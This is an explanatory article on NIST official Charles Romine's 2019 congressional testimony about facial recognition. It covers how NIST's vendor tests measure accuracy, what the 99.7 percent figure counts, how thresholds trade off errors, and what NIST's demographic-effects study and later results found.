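# Charles Romine's July 2019 testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee on facial recognition

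## The hearing and NIST's part in it

Facial recognition software compares photographs of faces and scores how alike they are. By 2019 several agencies of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were using or testing it at airports, at the land border and around the White House. On 10 July 2019 the Homeland Security Committee of the House of Representatives questioned four federal officials about it. Three worked for DHS, and the fourth, Charles Romine, came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce that tests how often such software makes mistakes.

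The hearing lasted a little over two hours, according to the times in the printed transcript, *About Face* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2020). Romine told members that the best algorithms reached 99.7 percent accuracy in one kind of search. He also promised them an autumn study of demographic effects, which are differences in an algorithm's error rates between people of different age, sex, race or country of birth. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) published it in December as *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. The DHS officials spent most of their time defending their agencies' existing use of facial recognition on travellers.

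### The witnesses

NIST's biography of Romine, a mathematician, lists a doctorate in applied mathematics from the University of Virginia, 15 years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory working on algorithms for supercomputers, and five years as an analyst in the White House science office. He joined NIST in 2009 and became director of its Information Technology Laboratory in November 2011, a post he held until 2023, according to the National Academy of Public Administration. The laboratory had more than 500 staff and guest researchers, and it also writes cybersecurity standards. As director, Romine managed the people who ran the facial recognition tests. The July hearing was his second such appearance in five weeks. He had given a very similar statement to another panel on 4 June, as recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

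Romine's laboratory's work on face recognition is mostly measurement. Since 2000 it has run the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), in which developers submit algorithms and NIST runs them on large collections of photos and publishes the error rates. Romine told the committee that the algorithms arrive as black boxes, and his staff do not examine how they work inside. The photos come from partners such as the FBI, which supplied 26 million mugshots for the 2018 round. NIST keeps them on servers with no internet connection, in a locked room that Romine could enter only with an escort.

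NIST also helps write technical standards, including a format for exchanging fingerprints and face images that is used in 160 countries. These standards are voluntary. A 1995 law directs NIST to encourage federal agencies to adopt standards that industry and government have developed together instead of standards the government creates for itself. NIST is not a regulator, and it cannot license a face-matching product or take one off the market.

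Romine testified alongside John Wagner, a deputy executive assistant commissioner at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and Austin Gould, who headed requirements and capabilities analysis at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). CBP, which had the largest programme, was matching international travellers' faces to photos the government already held. The TSA was trying out CBP's matching service at an airport security checkpoint in Atlanta.

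Joseph Di Pietro, chief technology officer of the Secret Service, was the last of the four. His agency had been running a pilot since December 2018 that looked for employees who had volunteered in footage from White House security cameras. It planned to end the pilot in August 2019 and then delete the images. Di Pietro said under questioning that if the software mistook a passer-by for a volunteer, the system would keep the passer-by's picture too.

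### How face matching works

Face matching has two uses. One-to-one verification compares a face with a single photo to check that both show the same person. A phone that unlocks for its owner does this, and TSA wanted to do it with the photo on a traveller's identity document. One-to-many identification compares a face with a gallery, a set of stored photos, to find out who the person is. A detective does this when searching a database of arrest photos for a face from a shop camera, and CBP does it when it looks for a passenger among the photos of everyone it expects on the flight.

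The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. NIST's *Annex 12* (2019), a technical appendix to the December study, defines the two possible errors as a false positive, which is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative, which is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common.

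Suppose a system scores four comparisons on a 100-point scale. Two of them pair photos of the same person and score 97 and 86. The other two pair photos of strangers and score 90 and 40. A threshold of 80 accepts both genuine pairs, but it also accepts the strangers who scored 90, which is a false positive. Raising the threshold to 95 rejects those strangers, but it also rejects the genuine pair that scored 86, which is a false negative. No threshold gets all four right, because one pair of strangers scored higher than one genuine pair.

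Which error is worse depends on the use. At a boarding gate, a false negative means someone has to check the passport by hand, while a false positive could let an impostor through. In a police search, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion.

NIST's *Annex 17* (2019) explains that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores because they contain more people who resemble the person in the search photo. Each algorithm also has its own scale, so a score of 95 from one developer's software does not mean the same thing as a 95 from another's.

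### Why the committee met

The newest complaint arose on 7 July, three days before the hearing, when the Washington Post and the New York Times reported that agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of DHS, had asked states to run facial recognition searches on their driver's licence photos. Researchers at Georgetown University's law school had obtained the records, which covered 2014 to 2017. Utah and Vermont had carried out such searches; for Washington State the records showed requests but no clear result. All three states let undocumented immigrants apply for some form of licence, so people who had handed over a photo in order to drive legally had unknowingly made themselves searchable by immigration officers. Vermont had stopped using the software in 2017. ICE sent nobody to the hearing, and *Facial recognition technology, privacy under scrutiny at House committee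 hearing* (Frazee, 2019) noted that morning that nobody expected it to.

A month before that, CBP had disclosed that hackers had taken photos of travellers and their licence plates from a subcontractor's network.

Committee chairman Bennie Thompson, a Mississippi Democrat, also brought up a July 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Rekognition, a face-matching service that Amazon sells to the public. According to *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018), the ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it with a photo of every sitting senator and representative, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. Nearly 40 percent of those false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 percent of Congress.

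The 28 members of Congress wrongly matched to people with arrest records were about 5 percent of the 535 members, a terrible rate if police would then visit the people matched. But each search compared one face with 25,000 others, so the test made roughly 13 million comparisons and produced about two false positives per million. A very low error rate per comparison can still produce many wrongly matched people when the gallery is large.

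The racial skew is consistent with academic research from the period, but 28 cases from a single run at a single setting are too few to give reliable error rates for any group.

Amazon responded that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. The default was 80 percent. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a company spokesperson who said this was acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs, but that Amazon guided police customers to set at least 95 percent. On 27 July, the day after the ACLU published, Amazon manager Wood (2018) recommended 99 percent for police work in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Amazon also reran the test on a larger dataset and reported that the misidentifications fell to zero.

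This objection is partly fair, because a threshold of 80 was lenient and a stricter one would certainly have removed some of the 28 false matches. But the ACLU used the default setting, as would any police department that never changed it. The New York Times noted that Amazon's own website used 80 percent in an example about matching an employee's face to a work badge. A false positive count of zero is also an incomplete result, because a threshold of 99 loses genuine matches too. Without knowing how many, a police force cannot tell whether the tool is still useful at the stricter setting.

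Thompson cited the 28 false matches in his opening statement and did not mention the threshold. Later that morning, Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, submitted for the record a New York Times article that included Amazon's first reply, with the 95 percent figure.

### A request to suspend, and two opening statements

The day before the hearing, 37 organisations wrote to the committee asking Congress to immediately suspend DHS's use of face recognition on the general public. The signatories included the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, but also the free-market groups FreedomWorks and TechFreedom. They argued that CBP had put the technology into airports without explicit approval from Congress and without formal rules on how it would use and keep the photos. They also objected that people had given the State Department their photos to get passports, and the government was now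 using them for another purpose. The letter cited the breach, the higher error rates that researchers had found for people with darker skin, and the risk that cameras near the White House would discourage people from protesting there.

Thompson said he was not opposed to biometric technology (identification by a bodily trait such as a face or fingerprint) and that it could be useful for security. He objected that DHS was expanding its use before anyone had settled questions about privacy, data security, transparency and accuracy, and he wanted answers before it went further. He called the ACLU result unacceptable because it meant that the technology's mistakes would harm some people more than others.

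Mike Rogers of Alabama, the committee's senior Republican, thought that stopping the use of facial recognition would be "an easy way to avoid hard questions". He pointed out that Congress itself had ordered CBP to record the entry and exit of foreign nationals by biometrics, and that the technology had only recently become good enough to do it. He also argued that an officer, who may check several hundred identity documents in a shift, gets tired and lets fakes through. Rogers wanted the software to speed up that work and the officer to keep the final decision. As for the driver's licence searches, he believed that nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in a government ID photo.

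Both men wanted the programmes to continue in some form with clearer privacy safeguards, so their positions were closer than they sound. According to FCW's *CBP defends facial recognition programs to Congress*, nobody on the committee argued for halting CBP's pilots, although some other members of Congress had. No committee member took up the 37 organisations' request at the hearing.

### The edge of NIST's remit

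After Wagner explained that CBP was photographing American citizens as well as the foreign nationals whom Congress had told it to track, Thompson first asked Romine whether NIST, which had been advising DHS, had looked at this expansion. Romine said no, that would be "outside of NIST's mission space", which was the technical evaluation of algorithms and the standards for them. Thompson then asked whether NIST had looked at how CBP managed the data after collecting it, and Romine again said no.

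He gave other members similar answers about the limits of NIST's role. John Katko, a New York Republican, asked what NIST was doing to make the software work better for darker-skinned women. Romine replied that NIST provided the evaluation and did not train anyone's system. When Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether the technology was meant to work alongside trained officers, Romine said that NIST was agnostic about that, though its research had found that people and machines did best together.

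Romine's answers were narrow, which matters because many others were relying on NIST's reputation. Rogers told DHS to keep consulting NIST's experts. A biometrics industry trade association sent the committee a long defence of the technology that rested largely on NIST test results. Wagner said, correctly, that CBP had brought in NIST to examine its data. NIST was also advising CBP on image quality and on where to set the threshold. But Romine's statement specified that NIST supplied guidance and data, while CBP set the threshold to suit its own goals.

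Val Demings, a Florida Democrat who had been a police commander at Orlando airport on 11 September 2001, asked who sets the minimum standard before an agency puts a facial recognition system into use. Wagner said that CBP did that internally, in consultation with NIST, DHS's own scientists and the vendors. Gould said that TSA would also make its own decision, and that it relied on NIST to "set the standards and say how well the algorithms are actually working". NIST measured how well the algorithms worked but set no error rate that an agency had to meet. Neither man named an outside body whose approval he needed before using a system on travellers.

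## The 99.7 percent figure and the differences between algorithms

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, asked Romine how accurate the technology was. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Romine first said that false negatives were extremely low for the best algorithms NIST had tested, then that accuracy "can range into the 99.7 range" for the best algorithms in one-to-many matching. McCaul thought that was a pretty good number. Romine answered that NIST reports the number and that it is "up to the policy makers" to judge whether it is good, but added that it was a high number for him.

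Later in the questioning, Mark Walker, a North Carolina Republican, repeated the 99.7 percent figure without mentioning the best algorithms or the kind of search. Katko did question the figure. He suspected that it was lower for some people, such as darker-skinned women, and Romine said that was correct.

### How NIST tests an algorithm

Anyone in the world can enter the FRVT for free. Developers write their algorithms to fit a programming interface that NIST specifies, and they never get access to the test photos.

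The software turns every photo in the gallery into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It does the same with the search photo and looks for the most similar templates in the gallery. NIST runs some searches for people who are in the gallery, to count false negatives, and others for people who are not, to count false positives. It publishes the error rates next to each developer's name.

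*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reported the test round that Romine described to the committee. The round covered 127 algorithms from 39 companies and one university, although the report's summary counts 45 developers. The main collection was FBI mugshots of 12 million people. NIST ran about 154,000 searches for people in the gallery and 331,000 for people outside it. It also used smaller sets of webcam photos, press and amateur photos, and faces cropped from surveillance-style video.

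The entries were prototypes from research laboratories, so a good result does not necessarily describe the product that a police force or an airport has installed. They were also changing fast. Between February and June 2018, some developers cut their misses by up to a factor of five.

### What the 99.7 percent counts

In his written statement, Romine cites the 2018 report and says that the best algorithms fail in about a quarter of one percent of mugshot searches. The closest result in the report came from a Microsoft algorithm, which missed the right person in 0.27 percent of searches when the gallery held one recent photo of each of 12 million people. It therefore found the right person in 99.73 percent of searches.

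This is almost certainly Romine's number, though he may have had newer results in mind. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), published two months after the hearing, covered algorithms that developers had submitted in November 2018.

The 0.27 percent is a corrected figure, and the raw one was 0.45 percent. Photo collections of this size contain mistakes. Every algorithm's miss rate fell in 2020 when NIST removed some images that didn't belong in the test, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person.

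A search counted as a success in this test if the right person's photo came first in the list of candidates, however low its similarity score, because NIST applied no threshold. The 99.7 percent figure covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. When the person is not there, the software still returns the most similar faces, all of them wrong, but these errors don't affect the figure. In a later talk, *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, a co-author of the NIST reports, put the false alarm rate of an algorithm used without a threshold at 100 percent.

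That is tolerable for a detective who is going to look at the candidates anyway. A detective willing to look through 50 candidates can do better than 99.7 percent. When NIST put each person's full history of mugshots in the gallery, Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.19 percent of searches, and failed to place them in the top 50 in only 0.06 percent.

But some systems run too many searches for staff to look through a list of candidates each time. Grother and colleagues give the example of a driving licence office that receives tens of thousands of photos a day and wants to catch people applying under a second name. The office has to set a threshold and review only the matches that score above it.

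### The same algorithm with a threshold

NIST also measured this case, setting each algorithm's threshold so that only 1 in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery produced a false positive. Microsoft's algorithm then missed 15.6 percent of the people in the gallery, compared with 0.27 percent before. The best algorithm at this setting, SIAT-1, missed 10.5 percent. In some of these failures, the right photo was first in the list, but its score was too low to count as a match.

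The threshold has to be so strict because a gallery of 12 million contains many lookalikes. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka calculated in their 2021 update, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, that even allowing a false positive in 1 of every 400 searches requires an error rate of about 1 in 5 billion comparisons.

Suppose an agency runs 10,000 searches for people who are in a gallery of 12 million and another 10,000 for people who are not. The table applies the 2018 miss rates for Microsoft's algorithm. The weak algorithm is hypothetical, with a miss rate of 50 percent, which the worst entries exceeded in some of NIST's tests.

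| | People in the gallery whom the search misses | Searches for people outside the gallery that return a wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, no threshold | 27 | 10,000 |
| Microsoft, strict threshold | 1,560 | 10 |
| Weak algorithm, no threshold | 5,000 | 10,000 |

So Microsoft's algorithm could truthfully be called either 99.7 percent or 84.4 percent accurate on the same photos. Romine mentioned false negatives, but nobody at the hearing asked him what threshold the 99.7 percent figure assumed. McCaul seems to have mistaken that figure for the chance that the system gets the answer right. Neither percentage applies directly to a boarding gate, where the gallery holds one flight's passengers instead of 12 million people.

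### The wide range, and the gains since 2013

Romine warned Rogers that there was "still a very wide range of performance" among the algorithms NIST had tested. In the 2018 results, miss rates within a single test ran from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50 percent. Grother and colleagues wrote that some developers' algorithms were uncompetitive and that nobody should deploy them.

The choice of algorithm mattered much more than the size of the gallery. Enlarging the gallery from 640,000 people to 12 million raised the best algorithm's miss rate without a threshold by less than 0.2 percentage points. An agency that quotes the best score in the test while running a mediocre product could easily understate its miss rate by a factor of ten or more.

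When Rogers asked what had changed over the previous five years, Romine credited convolutional neural networks, an explanation he had from the developers. Older software relied on particular features of the face, while a convolutional neural network learns from very large numbers of labelled photos. It passes small filters across the image to pick up simple patterns such as edges, and further layers combine these into larger patterns. For face matching, developers train the network to produce similar templates for two photos of the same person and different templates for photos of different people.

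NIST repeated its 2013 test exactly, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people. The best miss rate without a threshold fell from 4.1 percent in 2013 to 0.23 percent in June 2018. With false positives held to 1 in 1,000 searches, it fell from 9.7 to 1.6 percent. At least 28 developers now beat the best algorithm of 2013. In the three years before 2013, the leading developer had reduced its misses by only about 30 percent, and the others by around 10 percent.

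In his 2026 talk, Grother compared older and newer algorithms on a pair of photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photos, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 both gave a strong match.

### What still causes errors

Katko asked about the remaining gaps. Romine named image quality first ("garbage-in/garbage-out"), then old reference photos, injuries and anything that obscures the face. He also mentioned people who are not posing for the camera, such as a driver behind a windscreen or someone walking past.

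NIST measured the effect of ageing by putting the earliest photo of each of 3.1 million adults in a gallery and searching it with about 10 million newer ones. Microsoft's algorithm missed 0.32 percent of people when the photos were about two years apart and 1.6 percent when they were 18 years apart. Over the same interval, the miss rate of an algorithm from Rank One, another developer, rose from 2.1 to 15.4 percent. Both algorithms were among the more accurate ones tested, and NIST applied no threshold in calculating these rates. Software cannot do much about ageing, but an agency can take new photos on a schedule, as happens when people renew their passports.

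Ageing and poor photos also explain much of the gap between 0.27 and 15.6 percent. According to the 2018 report, for at least a tenth of the images, the software often found the right person but with a score no higher than a stranger might get, so a human had to decide whether the match was correct. Twins are even harder to identify, and all five algorithms that NIST tested on them almost always mistook one twin for the other, whether the twins were identical or fraternal and of the same sex.

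The mugshots in the main test were fairly easy to match because an attendant had taken most of them with the person facing the camera. In late 2020, NIST added photos from self-service kiosks that were not designed for face recognition. In these photos, people looked down at the screen, or the edge of the picture cut off part of the face. In the 2021 results, even the more accurate algorithms often failed to match more than 20 percent of the kiosk photos.

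This matters for Romine's figure because most of the cameras the committee was worried about did not take mugshots. A checkpoint where TSA controls the lighting and distance is much closer to NIST's test than a camera filming pedestrians outside the White House is.

### People and machines together

Romine's remark that people and machines do best together was based on a study that Phillips, Yates, Hu and colleagues published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2018, *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*.

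Participants looked at difficult pairs of face photos and rated whether each pair showed the same person. Some were forensic facial examiners, who compare faces professionally. Others were reviewers, who make quicker decisions in work such as checking visa applications, according to *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018), from the Australian university UNSW. The researchers also recruited super-recognisers, who have a natural talent for recognising faces, and used fingerprint examiners and students for comparison.

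The examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers did better than the fingerprint examiners and students, but individual scores varied widely within every group. Four neural networks from 2015 to 2017 all scored within the human range on the same test, and the newest scored higher than the median forensic examiner.

The researchers then averaged ratings. Two examiners combined did better than one, and one examiner combined with the best algorithm did better than two examiners. Averaging helps when the two sets of ratings contain different mistakes, which is a plausible reason why combining a person with an algorithm worked well.

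The result is solid for the task the study tested, in which a trained examiner carefully compared two photos. It gives much weaker support to the arrangement Rogers wanted, in which a busy officer makes the final decision. The study did not test officers working through a queue, and it averaged two ratings rather than letting one judge overrule the other.

Grother argued in 2026 that software is now far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time, as at a border. But he thought people might do better at telling twins apart, recognizing faces they know well, and ruling out a match because of a small feature that appears in only one photo.

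### Results since the hearing

NIST has since split the programme in two. Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reported that the matching tests are now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* says that the procedures for taking part did not change.

The best algorithms kept improving. By early 2021, the lowest miss rate without a threshold in a gallery of 12 million was approaching 0.1 percent. In a February 2023 update, the French company Idemia reached 99.88 percent accuracy in the 12 million mugshot category, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. If that is the same measure as Romine's, the best algorithm's misses fell from 27 to 12 per 10,000 searches.

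The gains with a strict threshold look far bigger. In 2021, with false positives held to 1 in 1,000 searches, the two best algorithms missed between 3 and 5 percent, down from more than 10 percent in 2018. NEC's *NIST Validation* reports that the company's algorithm missed 0.17 percent at the same false positive rate in 2022, and ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* gives 0.15 percent for NEC in 2024. A smaller gallery makes this test much easier, so these numbers are comparable with the earlier ones only if NEC's algorithm was also searching 12 million people. Even so, they suggest that using a threshold now adds far fewer misses on good mugshots than it used to.

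NIST paused the tests in the summer of 2025 to install new computers and photo collections, as Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported. The newest results are from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in every mugshot category, including the one with 12 million people, and had cut its errors on border photos by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The announcement did not include error rates.

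Grother's June 2026 talk gives a better idea of what the leading software can do. He put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search for it with other photos of himself. The algorithms ranked him first, with high scores, for some photos, including one in full profile and one taken 17 years after the portrait. For others, most or all of the algorithms failed to find him.

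He answered McCaul's question by saying that a search succeeds every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, and the search image is of reasonable quality and nobody has manipulated it. He added exceptions for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic effects and the details of the application. His list of remaining sources of error also includes children. When a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched for people whose gallery photos dated from their early teens, using photos taken ten years later, it missed 15.5 percent of the girls and 22.3 percent of the boys.

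The typical algorithm's improvement is less clear. The 2021 update reported miss rates from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50 percent, the same range as in 2018. At the strict threshold, all but two of the leading algorithms it compared had miss rates above 8 percent. In his 2026 slides, Grother shows large and lasting gains for Rank One between 2017 and 2026, but he also warns that accuracy varies between algorithms ("buyer beware") and that agencies may keep using old software.

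## The promised study of demographic effects

Rogers, Thompson and Katko each asked Romine about demographic effects at the July hearing, and he told all three to expect a report in the autumn.

Rogers asked whether machine learning had eased the concern that the software was less accurate for women and people with darker skin. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Romine replied that the effects were "diminishing" because accuracy had risen across the board, and that NIST was working on a comprehensive analysis.

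Thompson asked whether the software misidentified women and dark-skinned people more than anybody else. Romine said there were effects for age, race and sex, and that NIST was still quantifying them. Thompson asked again whether that meant women and dark-skinned people, and Romine said yes.

Katko asked how much the differences had shrunk. Romine could not say until NIST finished its analysis. He expected differences to shrink whenever overall accuracy improved as much as it had in the past five or six years, but he thought it unlikely that performance would ever be identical for every group.

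Romine promised less in his written statement than in his spoken answers. The statement mentioned only a report on mugshots from American law enforcement. He could have given some early numbers in July, because NIST had been publishing demographic results for one-to-one algorithms about monthly since 2017, although from smaller sets of photos.

### How NIST ran the study

NIST published the report on 19 December 2019. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four government collections: mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and pictures of travellers entering the United States. The border pictures were of lower quality than the others because they have to be taken quickly and in conditions that are harder to control.

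The mugshots were labeled by race. The other collections recorded only country of birth, so NIST used photos of people from 24 countries with little long-distance immigration and treated country as a rough stand-in for race. NIST did not measure skin tone.

NIST applied the same threshold to everyone, as nearly all real systems do. Most academic studies had instead compared groups' false negative rates at equal false positive rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. That method hides differences in false positives, which turned out to be the larger problem.

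Much of the public debate had relied on two studies which found that software for guessing a person's sex from a photo did badly on black women. Grother and colleagues pointed out that neither study had tested face recognition, which is a different task. Their report was the first to measure demographic effects in one-to-many algorithms.

### False positives

In one-to-one comparisons, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and in some cases by more than 100. Among the immigration portraits, people born in East Asia and in West and East Africa had the highest rates, and Eastern Europeans had the lowest. South Asians and Central Americans also had elevated rates, but slightly less so. In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates.

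Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Children and old people also had more false positives than middle-aged adults. These differences appeared even in high-quality photos.

A number of algorithms developed in China instead had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. This is probably because their developers trained them on more East Asian faces, though NIST did not test causes.

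NIST set the threshold of one algorithm, imperial-002, so that it would wrongly match 3 of every 100,000 random pairs of mugshots. NIST then used the same threshold to compare immigration portraits of different people of the same sex and country of birth.

| Strangers compared | False matches per 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Random pairs of mugshots | 0.3 |
| Two people born in Poland, same sex | 0.46 |
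| Two people born in Vietnam, same sex | 24 |

The Vietnamese rate is about 50 times the Polish one. A Polish impostor using the passport of another Pole of the same sex would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting past this algorithm, compared with about 1 in 400 for a Vietnamese impostor using a Vietnamese passport. An agency that relied on the 0.3 figure would underestimate the Vietnamese rate by a factor of 80.

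Still, a false positive in one-to-one verification requires somebody to present another person's document, which very few travellers do.

### False negatives

Differences in false negatives were much smaller, usually less than a factor of three, and depended more on the algorithm. False negative rates ranged from below 0.5 percent for some algorithms to above 10 percent for others, so for many travellers the choice of algorithm would matter more than their demographic group.

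In the mugshots, Asians and American Indians had the highest false negative rates and black people had the lowest. Grother and colleagues warned that this might have nothing to do with race, since the time between a person's two photos could have differed between groups. Alternatively, some algorithms may give generally higher similarity scores to pairs of black faces. With a single threshold, that would produce more false positives and fewer false negatives, a combination that researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and elsewhere had already found when comparing African Americans with white people.

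In the border photos, however, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates, especially if they were older. Poor photography is a plausible reason, because error rates with the good immigration portraits were so low that NIST had trouble measuring any difference. At a gate or checkpoint, a second attempt often fixes a false negative.

### One-to-many searches

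Most one-to-many algorithms also had higher false positive rates for women and African Americans, especially African American women. In Annex 16 to the report, NIST set each threshold to give white men a chosen false positive rate, such as 3 in 1,000 searches, then applied that threshold to the other groups.

But Grother and colleagues could not detect any difference in false positive rates for some algorithms. They named six suppliers: Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. One of these algorithms, NEC-3, was on many measures the most accurate NIST had evaluated.

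The six suppliers' algorithms also produced about the same rate of false positives regardless of gallery size. This suggests that they do more than compare the search photo with each stored photo separately. A gallery contains information that a one-to-one system lacks. For example, software could detect that a face scores highly against many different people and lower those scores.

None of this matters much to a detective who searches without a threshold, because the errors that count are made by the person reviewing the candidates. Earlier research had found that accuracy in this task also varies with the race and sex of both the reviewer and the people in the photos.

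### How the July answers hold up

Romine's argument to Rogers was sound for false negatives, because an algorithm that misses almost nobody leaves little room for differences between groups. It is weaker for false positives. Agencies usually choose a threshold that holds the overall false positive rate at a certain level. A better algorithm then produces fewer false negatives at the same false positive rate, and the gap between groups in false positives can remain as wide as before. Grother and colleagues noted that developers entering NIST's tests had mainly been competing to reduce false negatives.

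The main findings also contained no comparison with earlier years. Katko learned how large the differences were, but not how much they had shrunk.

Romine's "yes" to Thompson was right about false positives, but it left out East Asians and American Indians. It was wrong about false negatives in mugshots, where black people had the lowest rate. East Asians had some of the highest false positive rates, so dark skin cannot be the whole explanation.

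Romine's prediction that performance would never be identical across groups was largely right for one-to-one algorithms. In one-to-many searches, some developers had come closer to equal false positive rates than he had led Katko to expect. The finished study was much broader than the mugshot report described in his written statement, though it did not cover surveillance video, photos from the internet or the effect of different cameras.

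### Back before the committee

Romine presented the results to the same committee on 6 February 2020. According to the committee's transcript, Thompson opened by saying that NIST had confirmed "age, gender, and racial bias" and that some of the technology was not ready for widespread use. Romine then summarised the findings for one-to-one and one-to-many algorithms separately. In his written statement, he advised people not to think of facial recognition as either always accurate or always error-prone.

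Rogers arrived late from the National Prayer Breakfast and missed Romine's summary. He complained that within hours of the report's release, the committee's Democrats had tweeted that facial recognition was "even more unreliable and racially biased than we feared". Rogers thought the real headline was that NIST had found no statistically detectable race or gender bias in the algorithm DHS was adopting. Thompson replied that he wished Rogers had heard the testimony.

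When Rogers put his claim to Romine, Romine said that the bias was undetectable in the highest-performing one-to-many algorithms. Rogers asked what that meant. Romine began to explain, but switched to saying that achieving zero false positives was a big challenge, and never finished the definition. He came closer to one a few minutes later, when he told Thompson that NIST did not see the effect at a statistically significant level. This means that any difference was too small to distinguish from chance, though there may still have been one.

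Romine also told Thompson that one-to-one algorithms showed effects for African Americans, Asians and others. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said the testimony had been hard to understand and asked him to clarify. He confirmed that most one-to-many algorithms also showed differences, but that the highest-performing ones did not.

This slightly overstated the good news. Romine stated more carefully in his prepared text that some one-to-many algorithms, including some of the most accurate, had similar false positive rates across groups. An agency could not assume from this that every highly accurate product would have similar rates across groups.

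Rogers also described the technology DHS already used as free of racial bias. Romine could not verify that the NEC algorithm NIST had tested was the one CBP was running. Wagner, who had said in July that CBP saw no significant demographic differences in its own data, answered that CBP was still using an earlier NEC version and planned to switch to NEC-3 in March. The NIST result therefore supported Rogers's claim only for the algorithm DHS planned to adopt.

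### Two readings of the report

Rogers entered into the record papers from two organisations that defended the technology. One was the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group for security technology companies. It argued that the best-known government systems already used some of the highest-performing technology, and that the six suppliers with undetectable differences between demographic groups included the FBI's and CBP's. It conceded that NIST had found higher false positive rates for some groups in most of the algorithms.

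The web version, the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, called the error rates of one-to-one algorithms "absolutely low", generally below 1 percent. This almost certainly refers to false negatives. At a threshold like the one in the Polish and Vietnamese example, a false positive rate of 1 percent would be more than 300 times the intended level.

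The other organisation was the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* contrasted the best algorithms, which missed fewer than 1 percent of both black women and white men, with the worst, which missed up to 99 percent of black and white people alike. ITIF found this range unsurprising because the entrants included small research groups with no products on the market.

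The industry side was right that facial recognition does not inevitably produce large demographic differences, since some algorithms avoided them. It was also right that nobody should judge a good product by the worst entries in an open test. But a result for one of a supplier's algorithms doesn't necessarily apply to another, as CBP's older NEC version shows.

People worried about civil liberties, including Thompson, emphasised that most algorithms treated groups differently. NIST summarised its findings the same way, writing in its news release that the majority of face recognition algorithms showed demographic differentials. An agency that picked a product without checking would probably get one with this problem.

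Thompson claimed that some algorithms misidentified black and Asian Americans 10 to 100 times as often as white people, but that range describes false positives in one-to-one matching, not all errors. The study also gave little support to the tweet's phrase "even more unreliable", because it found small differences in false negatives and very low error rates for the best algorithms.

Advice from Craig Watson, who led NIST's image group, was more useful to an agency than either side's headline. Biometric Update quoted him as saying, "Know your use case, the algorithm that's being used."

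### Have the gaps narrowed?

In his June 2026 talk, Grother reported that false positive rates still depended on demographic group for most of the one-to-one algorithms that developers had submitted since 2019.

His main example was a March 2023 algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics, again with a threshold meant to give 0.3 false matches per 10,000 comparisons. When the algorithm compared strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the rate was about 0.6 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 50 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 139 for Nigerian women over 65. The highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest, a larger ratio than in the Polish and Vietnamese example. But the groups here are narrower, so the larger ratio does not show that the disparities got worse.

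Grother also asked whether the most accurate algorithm was unbiased. He showed results for an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. Its false positive rates still varied widely by country, age and sex.

False positive rates in one-to-many searches can also differ widely between demographic groups. Grother set thresholds so that about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women produced a false positive. At that setting, one algorithm's rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

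The make-up of the gallery adds to the effect. Grother gave an example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, in which the software never confuses the two groups. The smaller group has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 comparisons, and the larger group 1 in 10 million. If an agency runs 1,000 searches for people from each group who are not in the gallery, it should expect about 200 false positives in the smaller group, or 96 percent of the total, and 8 in the larger one.

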